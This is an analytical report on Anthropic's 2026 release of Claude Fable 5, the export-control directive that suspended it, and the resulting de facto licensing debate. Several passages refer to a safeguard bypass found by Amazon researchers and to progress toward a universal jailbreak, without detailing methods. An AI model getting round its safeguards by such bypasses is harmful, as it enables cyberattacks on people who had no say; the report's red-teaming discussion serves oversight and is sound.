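Published requirements are fairer than invitations, but Anthropic still has a lot of discretion. In an October version of the programme's rules, also titled *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access. It can withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

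The programme lifts only cyber safeguards. The biology restrictions still apply to security teams with Specialized Access, and researchers who need the model's full biology capabilities have to apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

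## What part did the US government play?

Anthropic itself decided to restrict Mythos Preview in April and to release Claude Fable 5 in June. No law required it to ask the US government for permission. It consulted officials, who helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but whether they approved the release is disputed. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline for nineteen days.

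### Anthropic's own rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish regular reports on catastrophic risks from its models. When the company releases a significantly more capable model, it must also explain how the model changes its assessment of those risks.

The policy did not require the April restriction. In applying it to Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment did not cover cyberattacks by users, so the policy contained no test of hacking risk that Anthropic had to pass before ending the restriction.

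### The law in May 2026

No US federal law required developers to get approval before releasing a model. Just Security pointed out that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully. California and the European Union had rules on transparency and risk for the largest models, but neither required a licence before release.

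Under export-control law, the Commerce Department can send a company a letter that immediately requires a licence for sharing a technology with foreigners. The government had never used this power to control access to an AI model, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. So Anthropic could release a model without permission, but the government could make it very hard to keep the model on sale.

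### Consultation before the release

By June, Anthropic had been working with US officials to test its models for nearly two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to government organisations for testing.

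This cooperation continued despite a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company challenged in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that relations seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic coordinated the launch of Mythos Preview with national security agencies.

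At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. That was probably the planned total, since The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* counted about 70 additional companies. Officials worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). That may have been true for 70 more organisations, although in June Anthropic had to ration Fable 5 among subscribers.

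The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Together, the two groups roughly match the 150 organisations Anthropic invited to join Project Glasswing on 2 June. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

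A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off access when the government asked. But the episode damaged trust. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls at the time, and the Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for them before the Fable 5 launch.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House was deciding whether to review new models before their release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a "brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), President Trump seemed about to sign an executive order in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed it. Anthropic announced its plan for a wide release during this delay, when nobody outside the government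 could be sure what the rules would be.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) promised not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Developers could submit a model for evaluation, and if the government designated it a "covered frontier model", it would get access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners did. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that earlier drafts had reportedly set this period at 90 days, and described the cut as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

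The order also stated that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, almost two months before the framework was due. Administration officials later complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order. This is a weak legal complaint, because the framework was voluntary and did not exist yet. But the officials may have meant that Anthropic knew the government wanted time to examine such models and should have given it more time.

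### Did officials approve Fable 5?

US officials almost certainly tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, since Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the government among the testers. Anthropic did not say how much of the testing the government did or what its testers concluded.

The evidence of approval is much weaker. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quoted a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government the planned date several times and the government did not object. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that it had received "explicit approval" to deploy the model. No official is known to have confirmed this.

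Both accounts could be accurate if one agency had consented and Anthropic's source was describing the rest of the government. Without a formal procedure, no agency had clear authority to approve a model, and one agency's agreement would not have bound the NSA or the White House. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it was deploying the restricted Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government", but did not say the same of Fable 5.

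### The directive of 12 June

The crisis began with the bypass Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

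The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an unspecified national security threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to have a licence to give access to either model to anyone abroad or any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed online.

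The government seems to have wanted the models offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued that officials were using export controls to try to stop the release for everyone.

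The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Rozenshtein thought export law applied most clearly to a model's weights, but those stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers, such as information needed for cyberattacks, are controlled technology. But export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to such use. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and settled the dispute with the government through talks, which left the legal question open.

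### The reasons each side gave

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said Amazon's bypass could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, the government used export controls only as a last resort. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

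Anthropic replied that these flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release a new one. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders later made a similar case in an open letter.

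One official partly answered this by telling Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. If so, a bypass of Fable 5 could be more dangerous than the same bypass of a weaker model, even if the first flaws found with it were trivial. The government published no evidence that the bypass unlocked more serious abilities, and Anthropic found none in its tests.

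Officials also gave a reason that had little to do with Amazon's report. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but not the government's systems. The official's reasoning was close to Anthropic's own argument in April that defenders needed a head start.

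Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the government's motives harder to judge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote that he could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery", according to Fortune (2026). A White House official said the directive was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute.

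### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by 14 June, but the first talks ended without agreement. A US official told Axios that the company arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA found Anthropic's changes inadequate, so the company made more.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained restricted (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

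The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier. Anthropic reported that CAISI had praised both the old and new safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected the first changes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were very strong by industry standards but still wanted this particular gap closed. Anthropic did not include CAISI's own findings in its post.

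In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved US organisations.

Under the arrangement, Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It would also give them earlier access to those models' safeguards and provide staff to help with testing. It would tell the government about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing and research. These promises went further than the single fix that Amazon's report required.

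### How a voluntary framework became hard to refuse

OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model widely.

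The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step had created one. The government was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request only after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

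The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Lawfare ran a further analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Critics of AI regulation reached a similar conclusion about the order's effect. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the supposedly voluntary order had established compulsory preapproval. The result for OpenAI and Anthropic can fairly be called licensing, but unlike a normal licensing system, it has no published conditions or way to appeal.

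### Who should decide?

The main argument against leaving such decisions to one company is that other people bear much of the risk. If criminals had used Fable 5 to attack hospitals, the victims would have included people who had never heard of Anthropic. Patients and hospitals had no say in the release, even if Anthropic judged its safeguards honestly. The company set the standard for those safeguards, judged whether they met it and earned money from the release.

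Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Shortly before the directive, Amodei published an essay proposing that the government have the power to block a model if outside assessments find unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". When the government blocked a model, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power, but only under a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

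The one real advantage of informal pressure is speed. The government got Fable 5 offline about a day after Jassy's call, whereas a formal review might have taken weeks. If the bypass had opened up the model's full hacking ability, a delay that long could have allowed serious harm.

But officials who can act quickly without published criteria can also act for bad reasons, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Conner imagined an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model, or holding back a company's model while approving a competitor's. He acknowledged that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, but the public could not check because the reasons and evidence were kept private.

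Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to behave well. The Atlantic Council pointed out that Anthropic's private settlement gave the next developer no guidance about what would trigger a shutdown. If reporting a weakness can lead to a ban, companies have a reason to search less thoroughly or keep quiet about what they find. The government learned of the bypass from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its partners in Project Glasswing. Other partners may now hesitate to report similar problems.

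The Atlantic Council proposed that CAISI lead the evaluations and that the Commerce Department restrict a model only after CAISI makes a written finding. For an emergency shutdown, the government would have to document "broad, ongoing harm" and inform Congress within 48 hours. The shutdown order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

Most of this would have improved the handling of Fable 5 without slowing it much. But requiring ongoing harm seems too strict. Nobody had shown that attackers were using Amazon's technique, and a government that has to wait for widespread attacks can't prevent them. A better test would let the government act on strong evidence that a bypass gives attackers a serious new ability. The government did not publish such evidence in June.

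### Was the release premature?

The suspension is weak evidence that Anthropic released Fable 5 too early. Officials were alarmed, but the only failure they are known to have relied on was a bypass that produced results available from weaker models. They allowed the same underlying model back after Anthropic added a classifier and promised closer cooperation. If they had thought the model itself was too dangerous for the public, they probably would not have accepted those changes as enough, unless they had also used the nineteen days to strengthen government systems.

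The UK AI Security Institute's unfinished tests are the strongest evidence that the launch was premature, because Anthropic knew before the launch that the institute was making progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also took less than three weeks to fix the bypass that Amazon's researchers found, so a short delay might have produced better safeguards. But the researchers found the bypass by testing the newly released model, and Anthropic might not have discovered it by waiting.

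Anthropic was less prepared politically. It launched Fable 5 a week after the executive order, soon after a dispute over who could use Mythos, and without a public statement from any agency that the safeguards were good enough. Waiting for such a statement might have prevented the shutdown, but in June no agency was responsible for issuing one.
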